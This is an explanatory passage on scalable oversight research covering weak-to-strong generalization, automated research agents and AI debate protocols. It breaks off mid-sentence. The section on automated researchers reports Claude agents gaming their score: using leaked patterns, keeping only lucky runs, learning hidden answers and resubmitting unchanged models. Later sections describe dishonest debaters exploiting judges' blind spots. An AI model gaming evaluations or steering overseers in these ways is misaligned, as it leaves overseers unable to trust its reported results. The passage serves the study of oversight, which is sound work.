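In the first of their two studies on law, medicine and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues found that people choosing between two options were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing. Chatting with the model raised this to 71%, still below the model's own 75%, even though the instructions had taught people the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in 2022.

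Participants showed some judgement, moving less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. To see how people had avoided its mistakes, the researchers read the 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both.

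The second study gave people far more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer.

The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group beat the model. In the first wave, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, in which participants earned $15 for each correct answer. The list's quality was probably part of the problem, since experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

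Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. The researchers attributed this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what a person already believes. GPT-4's explanations contained many true statements even when the conclusion was false, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one.

Ten more people answered the questions using web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer held the others back. But their results show that non-experts could answer the questions, so the difficulty of the material can't explain the failure to beat GPT-4.

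The 2022 result supports less than it first seemed to. It still shows that people and a model with different knowledge can do better together than either can alone, and that people can use a model well to find things in a text that they can then check. But the exam scores are poor evidence that people can catch the mistakes of a model that knows more than they do, which was the claim that mattered most for scalable oversight.

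### Has anything beaten simply accepting the model's answer?

As models improve, it gets harder for an oversight method to do better than accepting every answer. If a model is right 95% of the time, the method has to help people find the other 5% without leading them to reject too many correct answers. But accepting every answer isn't oversight, because a rater who always agrees with the model rewards its mistakes as much as its successes, so training can't correct them.

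In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than they did after hearing a modern leading model argue for the answer it chose. Debate between two AIs had beaten only an easier form of this consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned to it.

Broader research on people working with AI has found similar results. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is the case scalable oversight is about. The review found no overall effect in either direction among the newest experiments, from 2022 and 2023, so its findings may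 apply less to language models than to earlier systems.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In 2026 simulations by Zhang and colleagues, which involved no people, one model challenged another's answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers that were not revised after the challenge were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

Two results suggest that people can still add something. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's lists of criticisms improved them by removing invented bugs while keeping about as many real ones, though they weren't deciding whether the code was right. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they began chatting. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could have been chance.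 But they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating with newer models.

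## Can a weak supervisor bring out what a stronger model can do?

Critiques and question-splitting are both meant to help the engineer reach a better verdict on the log-in change. *Weak-to-strong generalization* leaves her verdicts as they are and trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that the model will become more accurate than those labels.

A model that can write a log-in system can probably recognize some of what makes one unsafe, so the engineer may not need to teach it about security. Her verdicts only need to show it that she wants to know whether the code is secure, and they might do that even if a fair number are wrong.

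In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

### Three training runs and one measure

For each task, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on true answers to half of the examples, and had it label the other half.
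2. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its training data.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which researchers on debate training also use:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

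Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The score is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same large model on science questions with two teachers. The weaker teacher's accuracy was 64.7%, and its student reached 82.2%. The better teacher's was 83.8%, and its student reached 89.5%. With a ceiling of 93.4%, PGR was about 0.6 in both cases, although the first student gained about three times as many points over its teacher.

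### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on chat preferences

Burns and colleagues used 22 sets of language questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct, and chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move. They also used the data that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models on, where the model had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred.

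| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Giving weight to the student's own guesses |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size | Passing labels up through middle-sized models |
| Chat preferences | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

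Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, which nobody had strong reason to expect from plain training. But the chat preference setting matters most for oversight, because reward models in RLHF are trained to predict such preferences. In that setting, the extra training on conversations added only 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR. Burns and colleagues conclude that simple RLHF will probably work poorly on models that surpass their human raters.

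They also didn't use the student's scores to train a chat model with reinforcement learning. They measured how often the student predicted the preferred reply, so the results don't show how much reward hacking such training would cause.

On chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. The researchers therefore had the small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught an even larger one, like the chain of assistants in recursive reward modelling. This worked well for chess, but in early trials it produced only small gains on language questions and none on chat preferences.

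### The confidence loss

The biggest improvement on language questions came from an added *confidence loss*. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and here it measures how far the student's answer is from a target. In plain training the target is the teacher's label. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own current guess, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's rounded guess

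Say the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, the student rates it as probably correct, which counts as 1, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the teacher's estimate alone would pull the student down towards 0.3, but this target pulls it up towards its own answer. α starts at 0 and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student at first learns the task mostly from the teacher.

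With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR on language questions rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Small students did slightly worse than with plain training.

The method uses the proportion of correct answers, which a real overseer wouldn't know. Burns and colleagues arranged for about half of the answers to be correct and set the rounding so that half of the student's guesses in each batch came out as "yes". When the proportion isn't half, they suggest estimating it from the teacher's labels, but a weak teacher might get it badly wrong when reviewing pull requests where serious flaws are rare.

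The confidence loss can also make a student more confident in its own mistakes. Lang and colleagues tried it on publicly available models, with GPT-2 as the teacher and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B as the student. On science questions, it raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, PGR fell from 0.04 to −0.11, so the student was less accurate than its teacher, which was right only 65% of the time. With a better teacher, the loss helped on BoolQ too.

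Their own method trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer. When it probably knows, training uses the student's answer, and otherwise it uses an adjusted version of the teacher's label. This beat the confidence loss on all three of their tasks with both teachers. But the student learned to make this prediction from other datasets with true answers, so its supervision wasn't entirely weak.

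### Why a student might copy its teacher's errors

Plain training rewards the student for agreeing with every label, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the student should learn to predict the teacher perfectly, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw students begin to learn their teachers' errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes before the student had seen every example once. On language questions, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to PGR. Finding that moment requires true answers, a difficulty that Kenton and colleagues' baseline run also illustrates.

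As with errors in a reward, random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. The student can't learn to predict random mistakes, so the correct labels outweigh them. But if the engineer wrongly approves every file that uses one unfamiliar library, the student can easily learn to do the same.

Burns and colleagues checked this by making sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than the labels, while students that could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly hardly improved on the teacher.

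In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Small models' errors seem to be hard for large models to imitate, which may account for some of the good results. To remove this obstacle, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every question, so that copying took no skill. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

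### How well does a small model stand in for a person?

That last experiment is directly relevant to the main weakness of the analogy, which Burns and colleagues discuss at length. Future models will probably learn from huge amounts of human writing and become very good at predicting what people will say. They may therefore copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copies the errors of a much smaller model.

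The researchers also worry that the strong model may have seen the answers before. Text written by people who can answer simple science questions is common on the internet, so a few labels may be enough to bring out that knowledge. If a future model knows something that no person does, it won't have read it anywhere, and that knowledge may be harder to bring out.

The paper partly addresses this second concern with an image experiment. The students had learned from unlabelled pictures, so they had never seen the task. An older image model, AlexNet, labelled pictures for them with 57% accuracy. The two students reached 61% and 64%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. Prior exposure to human answers therefore isn't essential, although the students were still learning categories that people can recognise well.

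The plan also relies on Burns and colleagues' assumption that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals of its own and so isn't deceiving its trainers. If it were deceiving them, weak labels might teach it what its supervisors want to hear without bringing out what it knows.

### When should the effect appear?

Theorists have since tried to work out which conditions the effect needs. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the strong model must first have had enough pretraining. In their simplified setting, learning a task means finding the right direction in a high-dimensional space. A strong model that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. One that starts close enough to the right direction moves closer as it trains on the weak supervisor's labels, until errors in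 those labels prevent further progress.

Their limit on the student's remaining error includes this term:

2φ² / μ²

Here φ is the most that the teacher's systematic errors can push training off course, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. Halving φ cuts the term to a quarter, but more training on the same teacher's labels doesn't remove it.

Yao and colleagues then tested real models saved at hundreds of points during pretraining. They trained each saved version on a smaller model's labels for which chat replies were more helpful or less harmful. Roughly the first 15 of 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B failed to beat the smaller model. Later versions beat it, and then the gains levelled off. This pattern fits the theory well, although the theory's picture of pretraining is very simple.

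How long the student trains also matters. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simple network teaching a slightly more complex one. When data was plentiful, the student corrected the teacher's labels early on, but training for too long could undo some of the gain. Burns and colleagues had seen the same early gain and later decline in much larger models.

By these standards, code review is a mixed case. A leading model has certainly read a lot about log-in security. But a human reviewer's blind spots are likely to be systematic, and without correct answers to check against, it is hard to know when to stop training.

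### Claude agents as researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported handing the problem to AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The three test tasks were predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, judging whether a maths solution is correct, and judging whether code is correct.

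Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, reaching a PGR of 0.97. Each agent had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. When agents started without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

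One of their methods, which scored 0.93, uses the fact that a preference between two replies shouldn't depend on which comes first. If the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, it should also give A 70% when A comes second. The method adjusts the student to make its answers both confident and consistent in this way, which can be checked without labels.

The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 shows that agents can search for methods very effectively when they have a score to improve. It is much weaker evidence that people could supervise a model smarter than themselves. Calculating PGR requires true answers, and the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set part of the search. A supervisor with no true answers couldn't run such a search, and would have to find a method elsewhere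 and hope it carried over.

The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on the other tasks, changing their settings but not their design. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

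They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. The 0.78 method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and combines the label with the strong model's own preference. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too simple.

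*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect methods like these to work unevenly. The method that scored 0.93 starts with a technique that searches inside a model for a signal separating true statements from false ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this technique and several related ones on data in which another feature was more prominent than truth. When the task was to sort political statements by accuracy, most of the techniques sorted them by political leaning instead. None worked reliably on such data, or when nearly all the training examples were correct. The weak labels in the agents' method may offer some protection, but in these tests, supplying correct answers to easier questions helped only partly.

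The agents also gamed the score. Some found patterns in the data that revealed answers without the teacher's help, some kept only their lucky runs, and some learned hidden answers from the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught, and had confined the main search to the chat task because it was the hardest to game.

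### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach from weak labels to bad behaviour. Its ten targets included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

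There was no weak teacher, so the researchers didn't use PGR. On each benchmark, they measured the share of the distance from the model's original score to a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the benchmarks. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

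According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were working to improve. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

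The comparison with people is less informative. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans had worked on, but it was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the top score from that many favours lucky results. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, and the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' score.

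In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. This resembles weak-to-strong supervision, but the two models were close in ability, and Sonnet 5 worked from audit scores. Because it was improving the same score that the researchers report, 65% doesn't mean that the early version was nearly as safe as the released one in other respects.

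An AI monitor flagged only 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their plans openly. Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to catch.

Both projects gave the agents something to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such measure, for example when someone has to decide what a set of related experiments implies about a system's safety. Agents could learn to do this work by generalising from easier tasks or through scalable oversight, but both approaches have unsolved problems. The paper suggests testing agents on research problems that people solved too recently for the agents to have learned the answers.

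## Why should debate between two AIs favour the true answer?

A model that criticises code can invent bugs, as CriticGPT did, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the code may believe the criticism. *Debate* lets a second AI dispute it. The two AIs argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to something the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI has written a large pull request, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation step by step to show that the value is right. The second objects to one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the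 company runs without understanding the rest of the pull request.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the original game:

1. Both AIs receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which AI said the most useful true thing.
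5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes each AI more likely to win.

Neither AI has to lie in a debate, because each chooses its own answer. The debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, developers can use the answers without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so training should push both towards honesty. They think the claim should be tested in each setting. They also argue that the AIs have to be opponents, because if both could earn a reward for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

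A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They never compare beaches or temperatures. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up defending Alaska.

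### Finding one false entry among 1,024

Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments with a true total of $600,000, and a dishonest AI claims the total is $601,000. The judge doesn't have time to add up the payments, so the dishonest AI has to give a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the two subtotals must add up to $601,000.

The true subtotals are $290,000 and $310,000. At least one of the dishonest AI's subtotals must be wrong, since the correct ones don't add up to $601,000. Say it gives $290,000 and $311,000. The honest AI says the second half is wrong, and the dishonest AI has to split those 512 payments in the same way. Again, at least one of its subtotals must be wrong.

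After ten halvings, one payment is left. The dishonest AI has to claim that it was $1,450, but the judge looks at the ledger and sees $450. The judge has done ten simple additions and read one entry. If the first AI had told the truth and its opponent had wrongly objected, every subtotal would have been correct, so the first AI's claim about the last payment would have matched the ledger, whichever halves the opponent chose.

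Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round, so a ledger with about a million entries takes twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues describe using the same method to count the primes in a huge range, and to check a long simulation by asking for its state at the halfway point.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory needed to answer them, to work out which questions a judge could answer with the help of debate. They assume the judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

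A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy in this sense. If an AI proposes solutions, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. An opponent who can reply extends the range further. The first AI now wins only if:

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts x

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

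One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in a game of Go with a limit on turns. Working out the answer directly could mean exploring an astronomical number of games. But if two perfect players play from that position, a beginner can count the score to see who won.

The theorem assumes *optimal play*, in which both AIs always find the best possible statement, and no real system could do that for every question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy. It shows that a judge's limited time doesn't by itself prevent the judge from supervising a much more powerful system, but not that people are good enough judges or that real questions break down into parts as neatly as a ledger does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems naturally take the form of a game between two opponents.

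### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them.

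| How the judge saw the picture | Correct with 4 pixels | Correct with 6 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a big difference because a liar who had named a digit couldn't switch to another when the pixels counted against it. The test was also strict, because the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge.

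The results provide little evidence about whether training would produce honest debaters, because these debaters weren't trained. A search program chose each pixel after testing 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, so the experiment approximates optimal play. The dishonest debater could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily, probably because the honest debater could reveal only bright pixels and so couldn't show the judge a gap where an 8 would have had ink.

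### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

In the ledger debate, the honest AI can add up each half to find out which subtotal is wrong. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which neither side could find the mistake, even though both knew the argument was wrong. They call this an *obfuscated argument* (*Debate update*, 2020).

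Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Known tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and a common kind of encryption depends on those factors being very hard to find. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding the factors.

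The debate could continue by splitting each range again, but the honest debater would have to guess every time. With ten halvings, the chance of guessing correctly throughout is:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The judge will almost always end up looking at a true claim and will rule for the liar.

The honest debater can easily counter this trick by explaining that failing to find a factor proves nothing when factors are so hard to find. The physics debates were more troubling, because Barnes and Christiano reported that they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. To construct one, the dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds relevant and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater will probably have included several false claims, and can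 use them to prove almost anything.

A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano mapped out less than half of an honest argument on one of the physics questions, and that part alone had about thirty claims. To rule for the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim. An expert may also know the answer from experience and have no short chain of reasoning to offer.

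Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't invalidate it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. They suspect iterated amplification has the same weakness, since a person can also split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

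In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making one AI write out every step of its argument before the other replies. The second AI points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can go through the steps one at a time, so it doesn't have to guess where the flaw is.

"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computing, little more than it takes to work through the argument, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest AI and the judge.

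A second version allows for people who disagree with one another. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. The AI has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the other AI objects, several people look at the study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least three debates in five, and repeating the debate makes the majority result more reliable.

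The number of human judgements this version needs grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's opinions. If a shift of one percentage point in those opinions can move the chance of reaching a given conclusion by at most five points, K is 5. When a conclusion rests on thousands of judgements and small shifts in them can change it, K can be so large that debate saves no work.

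The main drawback is the length of the written argument. For the log-in change, the AI would have to explain every part of all ninety files in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) warns that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The proof also assumes that both AIs can predict human judgements very accurately.

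### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, returns to splitting an argument into parts but changes who has to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each of them is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In each round, if the prover named the right direction, its reward is larger the further off the estimate was. The estimator's own later estimates serve as the check in every round except the last, which human judgement decides.

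Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one and will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it repeats the trick on that claim, the next estimate is off by at most 0.01. The dishonest prover therefore gains almost nothing unless it can find a flaw in the estimates, whereas in the original game an honest AI lost if it couldn't find the flaw in an argument.

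An estimator could abuse this by doubting everything. To protect an honest prover, the rewards grow from round to round, so that what it wins when human judgement exposes a false estimate outweighs its earlier losses. The proof that an honest prover comes out ahead needs two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*:

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

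Here ε is the highest chance that any one of the smaller claims has the wrong answer, and ρ measures how much such errors matter. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 10% chance that the conclusion is false.

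The estimator's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol therefore fails by rejecting some true but unstable arguments, which is safer than accepting false ones. A prover defending the log-in change would need enough tests that the case for the code didn't depend on any one of them.

The guarantees are weaker for deep or wide arguments. If the last round is worth up to 1, the theorem promises an honest prover an average reward of at least:

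1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, a faint signal for training to pick up. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computing also grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so the prover can offer only a few claims at a time. These are worst-case figures, and real debates might need much less.

Anyone reading the paper should use the July 2026 version. The first version's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

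### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits (single yes-or-no symbols) the judge has to read. They define a question's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that is always enough.

As in doubly-efficient debate, one AI writes out the result of every elementary step, and the other names a step that it says is wrong. In a calculation with 1,024 steps, ten bits are enough to name one. The judge reads that name, then the result of the step and the two values that went into it. For m steps, this takes at most:

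log₂(m) + 3 bits

The judge reads about 23 bits for a million steps and about 43 for a trillion. The method extends to every question in PSPACE, because the AIs can first hold an ordinary debate and then use these rules to argue about how the judge should decide it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't read far fewer bits than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a question a million bits long, the judge has to read about 20 bits.

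This result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, since it assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such short checks would still work for AIs with realistic limits. Bits are also a rough measure of human effort. A person can read the words "version 2.3" in a second but may need an hour to understand why the version matters.

### Will training lead to honest play?

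These theorems describe what happens when the AIs play well enough. The theorem for prover-estimator debate concerns an *equilibrium* in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds as well as it can, and the prover could not have gained by choosing a different strategy. Under the theorem's conditions, the prover in such an equilibrium almost always gives the correct answer. But training adjusts both AIs a little at a time, and the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium.

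Irving and colleagues describe one way debate could fail. Both AIs learn to be honest, and with no lies to expose, they forget how to expose them. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a mix of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists things that debate still needs, including "exploration guarantees", or some assurance that training will discover the better strategies.

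Prover-estimator debate at least lets developers see when training has failed because the prover can't find stable arguments that it understands. In that case, the prover's average reward falls below a known level.

### A judge with a blind spot

A majority vote can correct most of the random mistakes that judges make. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't remove systematic mistakes that all the judges share, and a dishonest debater can steer the judges towards them.

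Suppose the judge of the ledger debate reads 1,023 entries correctly but always misreads one payment of $450 as $1,450. The judge would be 99.9% accurate on a test of random entries. A dishonest AI that knows about the misreading can add $1,000 to the total and place the error in that payment. The honest AI then correctly picks the half containing the error ten times, which leads the judge to the one entry that the judge will misread.

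Under the original theorem, debate can at best reach the verdict that the judge's own standards would support after a complete examination. Irving has acknowledged that systematic human bias can make even that verdict unsafe, even if training causes no problems. He is particularly concerned about using AI for safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether a protocol could work with a judge who is always wrong about certain questions.

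In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Voudouris and colleagues argue that good average accuracy offers little protection, because a debater could steer towards the claims the judge assesses worst. They suggest using a jury whose members have different blind spots.

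A jury of AI models may not be diverse enough for this, and adding jurors who share a blind spot costs more without making the jury harder to fool. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often jurors made the same mistakes, on a scale where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. Juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and juries of MiniMax models scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Mixing models from different companies didn't make the errors independent either.

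## Does debate help a judge in practice?

The theorems about debate assume near-perfect players. Most experiments instead prompt two copies of an ordinary chat model to argue over a question with a known answer, then count how often the judge picks that answer. The models haven't been trained to debate, so the experiments can show whether hearing both sides helps a judge, but not whether debate makes a model honest.

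### Better than what?

A judge's score after a debate means little by itself, because the judge might have done as well without one. Researchers have used three main comparisons:

- *Direct answering*: the judge answers the question with no help.
- *Consultancy*: one AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, which is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask it questions.
- *Open consultancy*: one AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right.

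In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. But this design can make a single adviser look much less useful than it would be, because the consultant is assigned the right answer only half the time, and most models would choose it more often than that.

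A study of claims about COVID-19 gives an idea of the difference. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The detailed results show that people ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant was defending the true answer and 37% when it was defending the false one. If a consultant chose its own answer and was right a share q of the time, people's accuracy would be roughly:

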